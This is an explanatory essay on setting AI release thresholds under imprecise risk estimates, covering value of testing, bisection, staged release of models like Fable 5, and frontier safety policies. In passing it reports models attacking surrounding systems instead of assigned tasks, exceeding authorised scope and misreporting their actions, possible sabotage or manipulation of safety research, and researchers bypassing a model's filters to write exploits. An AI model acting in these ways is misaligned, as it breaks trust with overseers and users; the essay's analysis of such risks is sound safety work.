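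OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also compares the larger gpt-oss model with open models that other developers had already released. On most of the biology tests, at least one of those models scored at or near the same level. This comparison estimates what the release would add to the tools people already have, while the comparison with o3 concerns how dangerous the model itself is. A model could pass one comparison and fail the other, so a developer should choose which to use before seeing the scores.

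### What a test is worth before an irreversible release

A developer can't take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so it has to learn what it can before release. The value of a test is the average value of the developer's best choice after seeing the result, minus the value of its best choice without the test.

One of the developers who started with a mean risk of about 0.2% thinks *p* is either 0.1% or 0.3%, with equal chances. Open release is best at both values, so a test of whether *p* is above 0.2% is worth nothing to this developer, however accurate it is.

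The other thinks there is a 98% chance that *p* is 0.1% and a 2% chance that it is 5%. Without a test, its best choice is open release:

0.98 × 9 + 0.02 × (−40) = 8.02

With a fully reliable test, it would release openly if *p* were 0.1% and hold the model if *p* were 5%:

0.98 × 9 + 0.02 × 0 = 8.82

The test is worth 0.8 units a year, about a tenth of the value of the release, even though there is a 98% chance it will only confirm the plan.

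An unreliable test is worth less. At 90% accuracy, it would be worth about 0.45, and a "higher" result would call for safeguards instead of holding. Below about 74% accuracy, it would be worth nothing, because the developer should release openly whatever the result.

### Recovering a magnitude by bisection

*Bisection* is a way to find an unknown number by repeatedly checking whether it lies above or below the middle of the remaining range. Suppose the developer knows only that *p* is between 0.01% and 10%, a thousandfold range. For a range this wide, the useful middle is the one on a logarithmic scale, which is the square root of the product of the two ends. If *p* is actually 0.55%, the comparisons go as follows.

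| Reference value | Result | Remaining range | High end divided by low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.316% | Higher | 0.316% to 10% | 31.6 |
| 1.78% | Lower | 0.316% to 1.78% | 5.6 |
| 0.750% | Lower | 0.316% to 0.750% | 2.4 |
| 0.487% | Higher | 0.487% to 0.750% | 1.54 |
| 0.604% | Lower | 0.487% to 0.604% | 1.24 |

Each comparison replaces the ratio in the last column with its square root, so after *n* correct comparisons the ratio is 1000^(1/2^*n*). Five correct answers of "higher" or "lower" narrow a thousandfold range to an estimate accurate to within about 24%. If the developer had instead split the range at 5% and kept halving it in percentage points, the estimate would have been much less precise at the low end. If *p* were 0.1%, the developer would know after five comparisons only that it was between 0.01% and 0.32%.

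To choose among the three options, a developer needs only the comparisons at 0.375% and 3.5%. Bisection is more useful when the switching points are unclear because the benefits or damages are uncertain.

The difficulty is that every reference value in the table has a known size. Testers can choose the length of a task or the amount of help they give a participant, but nobody can test whether the yearly probability of a severe incident is above 0.487%.

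### Noisy comparisons

Bisection also relies on every answer being right. If each is right 90% of the time, the chance that all five are right is only 59%, and one early mistake permanently excludes the true value. The developer could run each comparison three times and go with the majority. That would take 15 tests instead of five and raise the chance to 87%, but only if the errors were independent. They may not be, because a model that recognises a test may well recognise it all three times.

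*Probabilistic bisection* handles mistakes better because it never rules out a value. The tester starts with a probability distribution over the possible values and tests at its median, the point with half the probability on each side. If the test is 90% accurate and the answer is "higher", the side above the median gets 90% of the probability and the side below gets 10%. The tester then finds the new median and repeats.

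In the example, the first test is again at 0.316%. Suppose *p* is really 0.1% and the test wrongly gives "higher". Ordinary bisection would permanently rule out every value below 0.316%, including the true one. With this method, the developer still gives those values a 10% chance, which rises to 58% after three correct answers of "lower".

This updating uses only the direction of each noisy result. According to *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* (2017), the distribution closes in on the true value exponentially fast. But the tester has to know how accurate each result is, and accuracy usually falls as the reference value gets close to the true one. *Probabilistic Bisection Converges Almost as Quickly as Stochastic Approximation* (2016) analyses an extended version that repeats the test at each point until the direction is clear. The number of repeats grows without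 limit as the reference value approaches the true one. The error shrinks at a rate close to one over the square root of the number of tests, so halving it takes roughly four times as many.

A developer can often stop well before that. If *p* is 0.4%, the developer will struggle to tell whether *p* is above 0.375%, but it would lose only 0.2 units a year by mistakenly choosing open release.

Sometimes the outcome is random. In 1948 the statisticians Wilfrid Dixon and Alexander Mood described the *up-and-down method* for testing how sensitive explosives are. A tester drops a weight on one sample after another, each time from one step lower if the last one exploded and one step higher if it didn't. The drops soon stay close to the height at which half the samples explode. From the counts at each step, the tester can estimate that height and how much samples vary. The method is especially common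 in anaesthesia research, according to *Estimates of Dose Response using the Dixon Up-and-Down Method* (Minard, 2020).

An AI evaluator could estimate a time horizon by giving the model a longer task after each success and a shorter one after each failure. The task lengths would settle around the 50% horizon, provided the suite contained tasks long enough for the model to fail.

Trials of new cancer drugs commonly use the *3+3 design*, which starts with a low dose and moves up, because they can't start in the middle of the range or keep the dose near a level that harms half the patients. As *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* describes it, doctors give three patients the starting dose. If none has a serious side effect, the next three get the next dose up. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the trial may move up only if none of them is affected. If two or more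 of the first three are affected, the trial stops. The aim is usually to find the dose at which 20% to 33% of patients have serious side effects, according to *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*.

The rules are easy to follow but give rough answers. A dose that seriously harms half of all patients would still pass 17% of the time. Researchers are moving towards designs that use a statistical model of all the results so far. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, a review of trials from 2020 to 2022, found that 74% used the 3+3 design, down from 88% in an earlier review.

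### How many trials without an incident are enough

A dose that harmed one patient in twenty would pass the 3+3 test 97% of the time. That is acceptable in a cancer trial designed to detect rates of 20% or more, but a 5% risk of a severe AI incident would be a reason to hold back the model. Rarer events require far more trials.

If the probability of an incident in each trial is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 0.375%, the developer needs enough trials that a *p* of 0.375% would produce no incidents less than 5% of the time:

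0.99625^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ 798

About 800 incident-free trials are therefore enough to put *p* below the switching point. (This number is roughly 3 divided by the probability at the switching point.) One incident would raise the requirement to about 1,260 trials.

In the release example, a trial is again one comparable model in use for a year, and nobody has 800 such trials. The developer learns almost nothing from a three-month preview without a severe incident, because even if *p* were 5%, the chance of seeing no incident in that time would be 98.7%.

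Developers can run far more trials of a single task. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks with Astra and found about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as with Sol. If a simulation of that size had produced no flags, the rate per task would be below about 0.006%, provided that the tasks were independent and representative. But at a rate of 0.006%, a service that handled a million tasks a day would still produce 60 such events daily, and the rate would not show how many of them would cause severe harm.

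Small tests leave much more uncertainty about the true rate. In tests that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing an assigned hacking task, Sol without its safeguards tried to attack them 56% of the time and Astra never did. Even if a model made no attempts in a hundred tests, its true rate could still be 3%.

### The staged release of Claude Fable 5

In a *staged release*, a developer starts with few users or strict limits, then adds users or loosens the limits as it learns. The approach resembles dose escalation, but the developer mostly watches for warning signs, because severe incidents are too rare to count.

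Anthropic released its most capable models this way in 2026. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group working on cyber defence. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use, but had extra filters that passed risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic said at launch that it had deliberately made the filters stricter than ideal, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The filters blocked almost all questions about biology.

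Three days later the US government imposed export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's filters and used the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one.

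How serious the bypass was depends on what it is compared with. The filters were supposed to block that kind of use, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* notes, so by that standard they failed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) instead compares the result with what people could do using other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If those tests are right, this particular bypass gave attackers nothing new. The tests don't show that the next bypass would be equally harmless, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the comparison it chose.

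Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic then began to relax the limits. After an update on 7 August, about 85% fewer biology requests were passed to a weaker model, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). With the next version, the company allowed users to look for software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic told users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity filters.

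A developer can learn safely from stages like these if harm shows up before the next step, the developer can undo a step, the system and its users stay the same between steps, and everyone can survive one mistake. Fable 5's release met these conditions better for some risks than for others.

The Amazon bypass became known within days, but a group using the model to develop a biological weapon might need months or years. A few weeks without incident after the August update would therefore be weak evidence that the update was safe. Cancer researchers have a similar problem with side effects that appear late, and *A regression based phase I clinical trial for late-onset toxicities* is one attempt to design trials that account for them.

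Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because the model ran on computers that it or its partners controlled, but doing so couldn't erase what users had already learned. Anthropic also warned that competitors might train their own models on Fable 5's answers and release the resulting abilities without safeguards, which suspending Fable 5 would not reverse.

The system also changed between steps. Fable 5.1 was more capable than its predecessor and had different filters, so the predecessor's record applied to it only in part. The users changed even more. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI at first restricted Astra's full hacking abilities to testers such as the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. These testers can find out whether the model is useful and whether its safeguards get in the way, but they are much less likely to show what criminals would do with it.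 OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which announced a similar preview for trusted partners in June, lists both kinds of question among the things the company wanted to learn.

Anthropic could fix a narrow bypass with a new filter, but a single failure in biology could cause a pandemic, which it could not undo. This may be why it began by blocking nearly all of biology.

*Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that releasing in stages would be unnecessary if companies were good at assessing risk before release and preventing misuse afterwards, and that it matters more because they are not. This is a good argument for starting small when the evidence gives only the direction of a risk. But poor risk assessment also makes it harder to know whether the first stage is small enough.

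### Keeping the reversible option open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions, such as building on a natural area. They showed that if people will know more later, a planner who compares only today's expected values will undervalue the reversible choice. The extra value that choice has because people can act on what they learn is called *quasi-option value*.

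Suppose the developer thinks there is a 2% chance that *p* is 5% and a 98% chance that it is 0.1%. Suppose also that open release is irreversible, that the model will be in use for ten years, and that better tests will reveal the true *p* after one year.

| Plan | Value over ten years |
|---|---|
| Open release now | 80.2 |
| Safeguards for a year, then open release whatever the tests show | 78.8 |
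| Safeguards for a year, then the best option for the true *p* | 86.0 |
| Holding for a year, then the best option for the true *p* | 79.4 |

A developer that ignored what it would learn would compare the first two plans and release openly. Acting on the new information adds 7.2 units, which is the quasi-option value, and makes a year with safeguards the best plan.

The bottom row shows the effect of delay. Holding for a year brings the same information, but the developer gives up so much benefit that it would do better to release openly at once. Holding is worthwhile only if the answer arrives within about 11 months. The developer loses much less by releasing with safeguards while it waits, so this option remains better than immediate open release if the answer takes up to about 3.6 years.

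All of this depends on the developer learning something. If it just waited to see whether an incident occurred, a year without one would lower the probability that the risk is 5% only from 2% to 1.9%. For the developer that thinks *p* is 0.1% or 0.3%, open release is best at either value, so it would lose 1.4 units by spending a year with safeguards and gain nothing.

Companies describe the same trade-off. Anthropic estimated that holding Fable 5 until its biology filters were more precise would have delayed the general release by "weeks or months", and it preferred to release the model with filters that were too broad. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 preview at the US government's request, but objected that such restrictions keep the best tools from people who need them, including network defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company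 acknowledged these limits would prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities while AI-assisted attacks were increasing. When attacks are increasing, waiting can also cause irreversible harm, which the example leaves out by giving holding a value of zero.

OpenAI said it would widen access to Astra's hacking abilities once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration". Outsiders can't judge from that phrase whether the delay does more good than harm. They would need OpenAI to say which results would lead it to widen access, which would lead it to tighten the limits, and how long it expected to wait for them.

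## How frontier safety policies set thresholds under imprecise estimates

A frontier safety policy is meant to settle that kind of question before the results come in. Its writers have to name a result that will trigger stronger safeguards or a delay, even though the estimates will be rough. Developers have tried treating a danger as present until they can rule it out, acting some distance before a threshold, comparing new models with older or rival ones, and asking for a written argument that a model is safe enough. None of these methods requires an estimate of *p*, but each depends on some other quantity that policies often leave out.

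### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The most direct policy would set a *risk threshold*, a limit on the probability of a given harm, as other industries do. Ziosi and colleagues note that British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. These two figures divide risks into three ranges, much as the switching points do in the release example.

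Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that AI developers seldom base decisions directly on risk thresholds because they are harder to evaluate reliably than capability thresholds, though more principled. They recommended that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

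In the release example, suppose that 40 groups want to cause a severe incident and that each has a 5% chance of trying in a given year, for an average of two attempts a year. If *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model's help, *p* is about 2*s*. The switching point of *p* = 0.375% corresponds to an *s* of about 0.19%, so the developer could set its capability threshold there. Checking a model against that threshold would be hard, because testers would need to see about 1,600 attempts with no successes to be 95% confident that *s* was lower.

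According to Ziosi and colleagues, capability thresholds were still the usual criterion in 2026, though some developers linked theirs to general descriptions of harm. They object that such thresholds often neglect conditions outside the model, such as how many people want to do harm. If the number of groups in the example rose from 40 to 160, the same model would be four times as dangerous but no closer to its capability threshold.

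The thresholds use words instead of numbers. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach the "Critical" level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". Testers have to decide how much help is significant and how many systems are "many".

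### Acting when a danger cannot be ruled out

Anthropic's May 2025 policy required it to show that a model was far enough below each threshold before keeping its existing safeguards. If it was "unable to make the required showing", it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". The company could therefore act while it was still unsure what the model could do.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stronger protections called ASL-3, which included filters to stop the model from helping with weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had passed the threshold for helping novices, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In one of its trials, people drawing up a plan to acquire a biological weapon scored about 63% with Opus 4 and 25% with only the internet.

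OpenAI took the same approach two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. It was the first product OpenAI treated as "High" in biological capability. OpenAI described the rating as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

In August 2026, OpenAI applied this reasoning to the higher "Critical" level. After testing its upcoming Astra model for a few days, it concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, and it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes further delays, which were also related to a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning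 on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

No test can show that the chance of a danger is zero, so "ruled out" has to mean that the chance is low enough. A footnote in Anthropic's 2025 policy covered cases where the company was "unable to rule out the risk to our satisfaction", but the policy did not specify what probability would be low enough.

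The right probability depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose *p* is 0.1% if the model is below the threshold. Unnecessary safeguards then cost the developer in the release example 2.2 units a year. If the model is past the threshold and *p* is 5%, leaving the safeguards out costs 37. The developer should add them if the chance that the model is past the threshold is above

2.2 / (2.2 + 37) = 5.6%

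| Value of *p* if the model is past the threshold | Cost of missing safeguards | Add safeguards if the chance of being past it is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 69% |
| 1% | 5 | 31% |
| 5% | 37 | 5.6% |
| 10% | 77 | 2.8% |

A developer that treated a danger as ruled out when its probability was 10% would be too cautious in the first two rows and not cautious enough in the last two. The rule is sound only if the developer publishes the probability it uses, and the developer needs at least a rough idea of the harm beyond the threshold to defend that probability.

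A developer's own interests may also lead it to choose a different probability. If it bore only a tenth of the harm from an incident but the whole cost of safeguards, then in the 5% row it would gain from adding them only when the chance was above 74%. The costs can be substantial. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 security standard alone to require 5% to 10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. Williams and Freund report that one reason Anthropic gave for rewriting its policy in 2026 was that the company had an incentive not to declare that it had passed a threshold, because passing one could trigger very costly measures or even a pause.

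Ruling dangers out also becomes harder as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But it admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much like the one it would have had to produce if the model had passed the threshold. This was sensible, since writing a report is far less burdensome than pausing and is therefore worth doing at a much lower probability of danger.

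Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. Anthropic now commits to discussing in its risk reports whether it *believes* it has crossed a threshold. When the evidence is unclear, this is a weaker requirement than having to assume it has.

### Safety margins and early warnings

A developer can also act before a model reaches the threshold, which leaves a *safety margin* for errors in the test and for progress before the next test.

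Anthropic's original 2023 policy set this distance at a factor of six in *effective compute*, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic abandoned the figure in October 2024. It had found that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish such a margin, and that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions" of how far its models were from the threshold.

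A 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses early-warning evaluations. Each has an "alert threshold" meant to show when a model may reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the dangerous level. Google thought a revised version of the model might reach it within months and sped up its work on safeguards.

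How early the alert should come depends on how fast models improve. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If a developer tests every three months, the horizon can grow between tests by a factor of

2^(3/3.6) ≈ 1.8

so the alert must sit about 1.8 times below the threshold. For a threshold of 40 hours, that means about 22 hours.

| Doubling time | Margin if tests run every 3 months | Margin if tests run every 6 months |
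|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |

This calculation needs a growth rate, so a developer who knows only that each model is better than the last can't tell whether the margin should be 1.3 or 8. A 10% error in the doubling time, which is more than ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found, would still leave the margin between 1.7 and 1.9. But a margin that also covered the possible 2.3-fold error in the horizons themselves would have to be about 4.1, which would lower the alert from 22 hours to below 10.

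Progress also comes in jumps. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 2.5 times its estimate for Opus 4.5, released less than three months earlier, though both estimates were very uncertain. A developer with a margin of 1.8 could have gone from below the alert to above the threshold in a single release. The developer also needs time to build the safeguards after the alert. If that takes two months, the margin needed for growth alone rises from 1.8 to 2.6.

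The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must "take into account potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in three things:

- the sources of the risk, including improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment
- the assessment itself, including weak elicitation and how accurate similar assessments have been
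- the safeguards, including the chance that people get around them

The Code doesn't set a number. The 4.1 in the example allows for some of the growth and measurement error, but not for failed safeguards. A developer can't simply multiply in a factor for those, because an attacker who gets past a filter doesn't make the model more capable. The developer would have to convert everything into risk, which capability thresholds were supposed to avoid.

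Margins are also difficult to apply to thresholds defined in words. A horizon of 22 hours is shorter than one of 40 hours by a factor of 1.8, but nobody can say what level of help is below "significantly help" by the same factor. In practice, testers set the alert on a substitute measure, such as a score on a set of practical tasks.

A test used in place of a threshold can stop being useful once a model passes it. In 2025, Anthropic considered both of its thresholds for automated AI research ruled out if it could show that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, already within that range. When a model passed this checkpoint, Anthropic had to test for the thresholds themselves, and by February 2026 it was struggling to rule one of them out.

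### Comparing a model with its predecessors and rivals

A policy can instead require a new model to be no more dangerous than something that already exists. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to a European transport rule, known by its French initials GAMAB, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the best existing one. Such a standard requires only a directional finding. For example, testers may be able to show that a new train is safer than the old one without knowing the accident rate of either.

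A comparative safety standard is only as good as its reference model. Under the EU Code, a company does not need independent outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The company must know the reference model well, and there must be no reasonable grounds for thinking that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. Without conditions like these, a company could meet a comparative standard with a model that is only slightly less dangerous than a very dangerous one.

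OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its safety policy, says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line. According to The Decoder, OpenAI can adjust its requirements only if overall risk does not increase. OpenAI also said it would confirm that conditions had really changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

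The condition on overall risk depends on what counts as an increase. In the release example, suppose a rival releases a model openly and *p* from that model alone is 1%. Weakening the developer's safeguards might add almost no risk if attackers would use either model equally well. If the two models appeal to different attackers, it could add nearly as much risk as if the rival's model did not exist. A developer cannot tell which case applies just from finding that the rival's model is more dangerous.

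Anthropic applies this reasoning in its marginal risk analysis, but commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. The policy also includes a comparison with competitors' protections that can only strengthen Anthropic's safeguards. If a competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

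Total risk can rise even if every developer follows a comparative standard. Suppose five developers each have a model with a *p* of 0.2%, and the risks are independent. The yearly chance of at least one incident is then about 1%. If all five let *p* rise to 0.8%, each still matches the others, but the overall chance is nearly 4%. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" dynamic, in which developers measure themselves against a moving baseline and nobody notices the rise in absolute risk.

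Fixing the baseline at a past date keeps it from rising as new models are released. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon compares what a team could do using the model with what it could do in a world that had only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. A model may add little to what last year's models could do but still add a lot to what was possible in 2021. But evaluators can no longer run the comparison directly, because trial participants today may have learned things from newer models.

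### Whether OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on a comparison

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which people had expected in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex the following month. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the scope of what users had authorised and the other on reporting what it had done during a task. These results are comparative, but CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests an absolute standard.

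The comparison alone would not have justified the decision, because if the predecessor was safe enough to release, a slightly worse model might be too, just as a *p* above 0.2% may still be below the switching point of 0.375%. OpenAI also needed either a minimum standard or a rule against releasing any model that did worse than the last.

The words "the bar" make it more likely that OpenAI applied a minimum standard and used the comparison with the model's predecessor as evidence that the model fell short. OpenAI had also announced in August that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and it did not mention a predecessor. Outsiders could be more confident that there is a minimum standard if OpenAI published the scores a model needs to pass, or if it held back a model that had improved on its predecessor but was still not good enough.

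### Written arguments in place of fixed levels

Anthropic's earlier policies matched each capability threshold with a set of required safeguards. Since February 2026, Anthropic has instead recommended that developers whose models pass a threshold make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. Anthropic says it found lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and cannot yet specify in detail which tests or safeguards will be needed.

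The argument must address the specific danger. For known kinds of chemical and biological weapon, the developer should show that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing it. For sabotage by the model itself, a developer may at first rely heavily on showing that the model can't do it. As that becomes harder to show, the developer will need evidence from monitoring, restrictions on what the model can do inside the company, and tests of whether it tends to deceive people. Once AI systems do much of the research behind the argument, Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence, because the systems might have manipulated the results.

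This approach suits imprecise evidence in some ways. A developer can combine a lower bound from one test with a comparison from another and explain how much weight each deserves. It can also respond in proportion when something goes wrong, whereas a fixed list of safeguards is either met or not. For example, Anthropic could report how far the filter gap on its contractor platforms had weakened its case, and correct its rating.

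Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment looks like, and it would prefer that outside bodies judge whether an argument is strong enough. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on its own reports. The policy requires an outside review only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need.

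Engineers have used written safety arguments, called *safety cases*, for decades, but the method can fail. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the work as paperwork to confirm that assumption, and missed the dangers that caused the fire.

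Williams and Freund see a similar weakness in Anthropic's new policy. They say the company will "effectively be grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. The strong argument is also only a recommendation to the industry. The 2025 policy committed Anthropic to explaining, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher, how it had reduced misalignment risks to acceptable levels. The new policy drops this commitment. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have made more promises that do not depend on its competitors, such as a minimum budget for safety goals or a board vote before releasing models above a certain level.

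Their first reaction to the policy was negative, but they came to view it more favourably. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. It also began publishing its reasons for going ahead with a model, including models it uses only internally, which no other developer does in a structured way. They think the balance of good and harm will depend on how Anthropic carries out the change and whether other companies copy the reports or only the looser commitments.

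### The burden of proof

Under the 2025 "rule out" rule, Anthropic had to show that a model was safe enough. Governments that regulate AI can likewise require developers to show that their models are safe, or they can act only when someone has shown that a model is dangerous. When the evidence gives only the direction of a risk, it may be impossible to show either, and the model would then be restricted under the first approach but not the second.

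In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue against setting too high a standard of evidence before regulators may act. They think such a standard leads people to neglect risks that are hard to study, and they point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence. They believe AI regulation should first aim to produce the missing evidence, for example by making developers register their models and report incidents, and by protecting whistleblowers.

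Other researchers want regulators to understand the risks better before imposing heavy restrictions. Bommasani and colleagues argue in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) that policy should rest on scientific understanding of what AI adds to existing dangers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor making society more resilient over taking drastic measures against speculative risks, partly because such measures can concentrate power over AI. These writers also support more research and greater transparency, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues mainly about what to do before the evidence arrives.

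The release example shows that either default can lead to large losses. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of being past its threshold, and *p* is 0.1% if it is not. A regulator that waits for proof of danger allows open release, while one that demands proof of safety requires safeguards.

| Value of *p* if the model is past the threshold | Open release | Release with safeguards | Costly default |
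|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.2 | 6.6 | Demanding proof of safety loses 1.6 |
| 5% | −0.8 | 4.8 | Waiting for proof of danger loses 5.6 |

Waiting causes the bigger loss, but only because this example assumes a very large loss from a severe incident and a fairly small one from safeguards. If holding the model were the only precaution, demanding proof of safety in the first row would lose 8.2, and the case for waiting would be much stronger.

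The default also affects who looks for evidence. A developer has better access to its own models than anyone else, but if others must prove that a model is dangerous, the developer has little reason to run tests that might help them. If the developer must show that the model is safe, it has a reason to run tests, but also to choose ones the model will pass. Casper and colleagues' proposals would help with the weak incentive to test, whatever standard a regulator later adopts. Independent evaluators who can choose their own tests would help with the problem of developers picking favorable ones.

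### Quantified risk models

A developer could avoid some of these problems by estimating the risk directly. In a quantified risk model, analysts divide a scenario into steps, such as planning an attack, obtaining materials and carrying it out. They estimate the probability of each step with and without AI, then multiply the probabilities for each case.

Researchers have begun to connect such models to AI tests. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a pilot study that gave experts information from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and asked them to estimate probabilities for a cyberattack scenario. Murray and colleagues, who ran the study, considered the method promising but in need of improvement. Ziosi and colleagues cite this and several related proposals as ways to help developers justify setting a capability threshold at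 one level instead of another.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this approach for the most extreme risks. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they argue that forecasters have no similar past events to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so their figures are little more than guesses. Their argument is weaker for cyberattacks, which happen every day and leave records, than for a pandemic from a new kind of pathogen or sabotage by an AI system.

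Nuclear engineers had a similar dispute in the 1970s. The American government's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the probability of a serious accident by combining the failure rates of individual parts. In 1978, a review committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated their margins of error. The nuclear regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a small leak of cooling water and mistakes by operators led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The study had identified small leaks and human error as major contributors to risk, and after the accident regulators returned to its methods.

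An AI developer could likewise learn something useful from a model whose final figure it doesn't trust. Suppose it thinks that between 40 and 160 groups might attempt an attack, each with a 5% chance of trying in a year, and that *s*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is between 0.01% and 0.5%. Then *p* could be anywhere from 0.02% to 4%, so any of the three options could be best. If the developer learned that there were 40 groups, *p* could be at most 1%, so the developer could rule out holding but couldn't choose between the two kinds of release. If it learned instead that *s* was below 0.04%, *p* would be below 0.32% even with 160 groups, and open release would be best.

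The developer can therefore use 0.04% as a reference value for *s* in its next test, though confirming by direct trial that *s* is lower would take about 7,500 attempts, all of them failures. A more practical test would look for a step in the attack that the AI model reliably fails to help with and that attackers can't complete another way.

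## Anthropic's threshold for doubled AI progress in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether AI was improving at least twice as fast as it would have without AI's help in the research, which was the threshold in its safety policy. By August the company accepted that its models were speeding up its work considerably, but most estimates of how much faster AI was improving were close to that threshold.

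### What counts as doubling

If AI systems do most of the research on AI, the other dangers in Anthropic's policy could develop very quickly. The version of the policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 therefore has a threshold for automated research, which Anthropic can reach in two ways. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second, "dramatic acceleration", has three conditions:

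- Anthropic must "observe or expect" that AI capabilities overall are improving at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power, for example.
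- Even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

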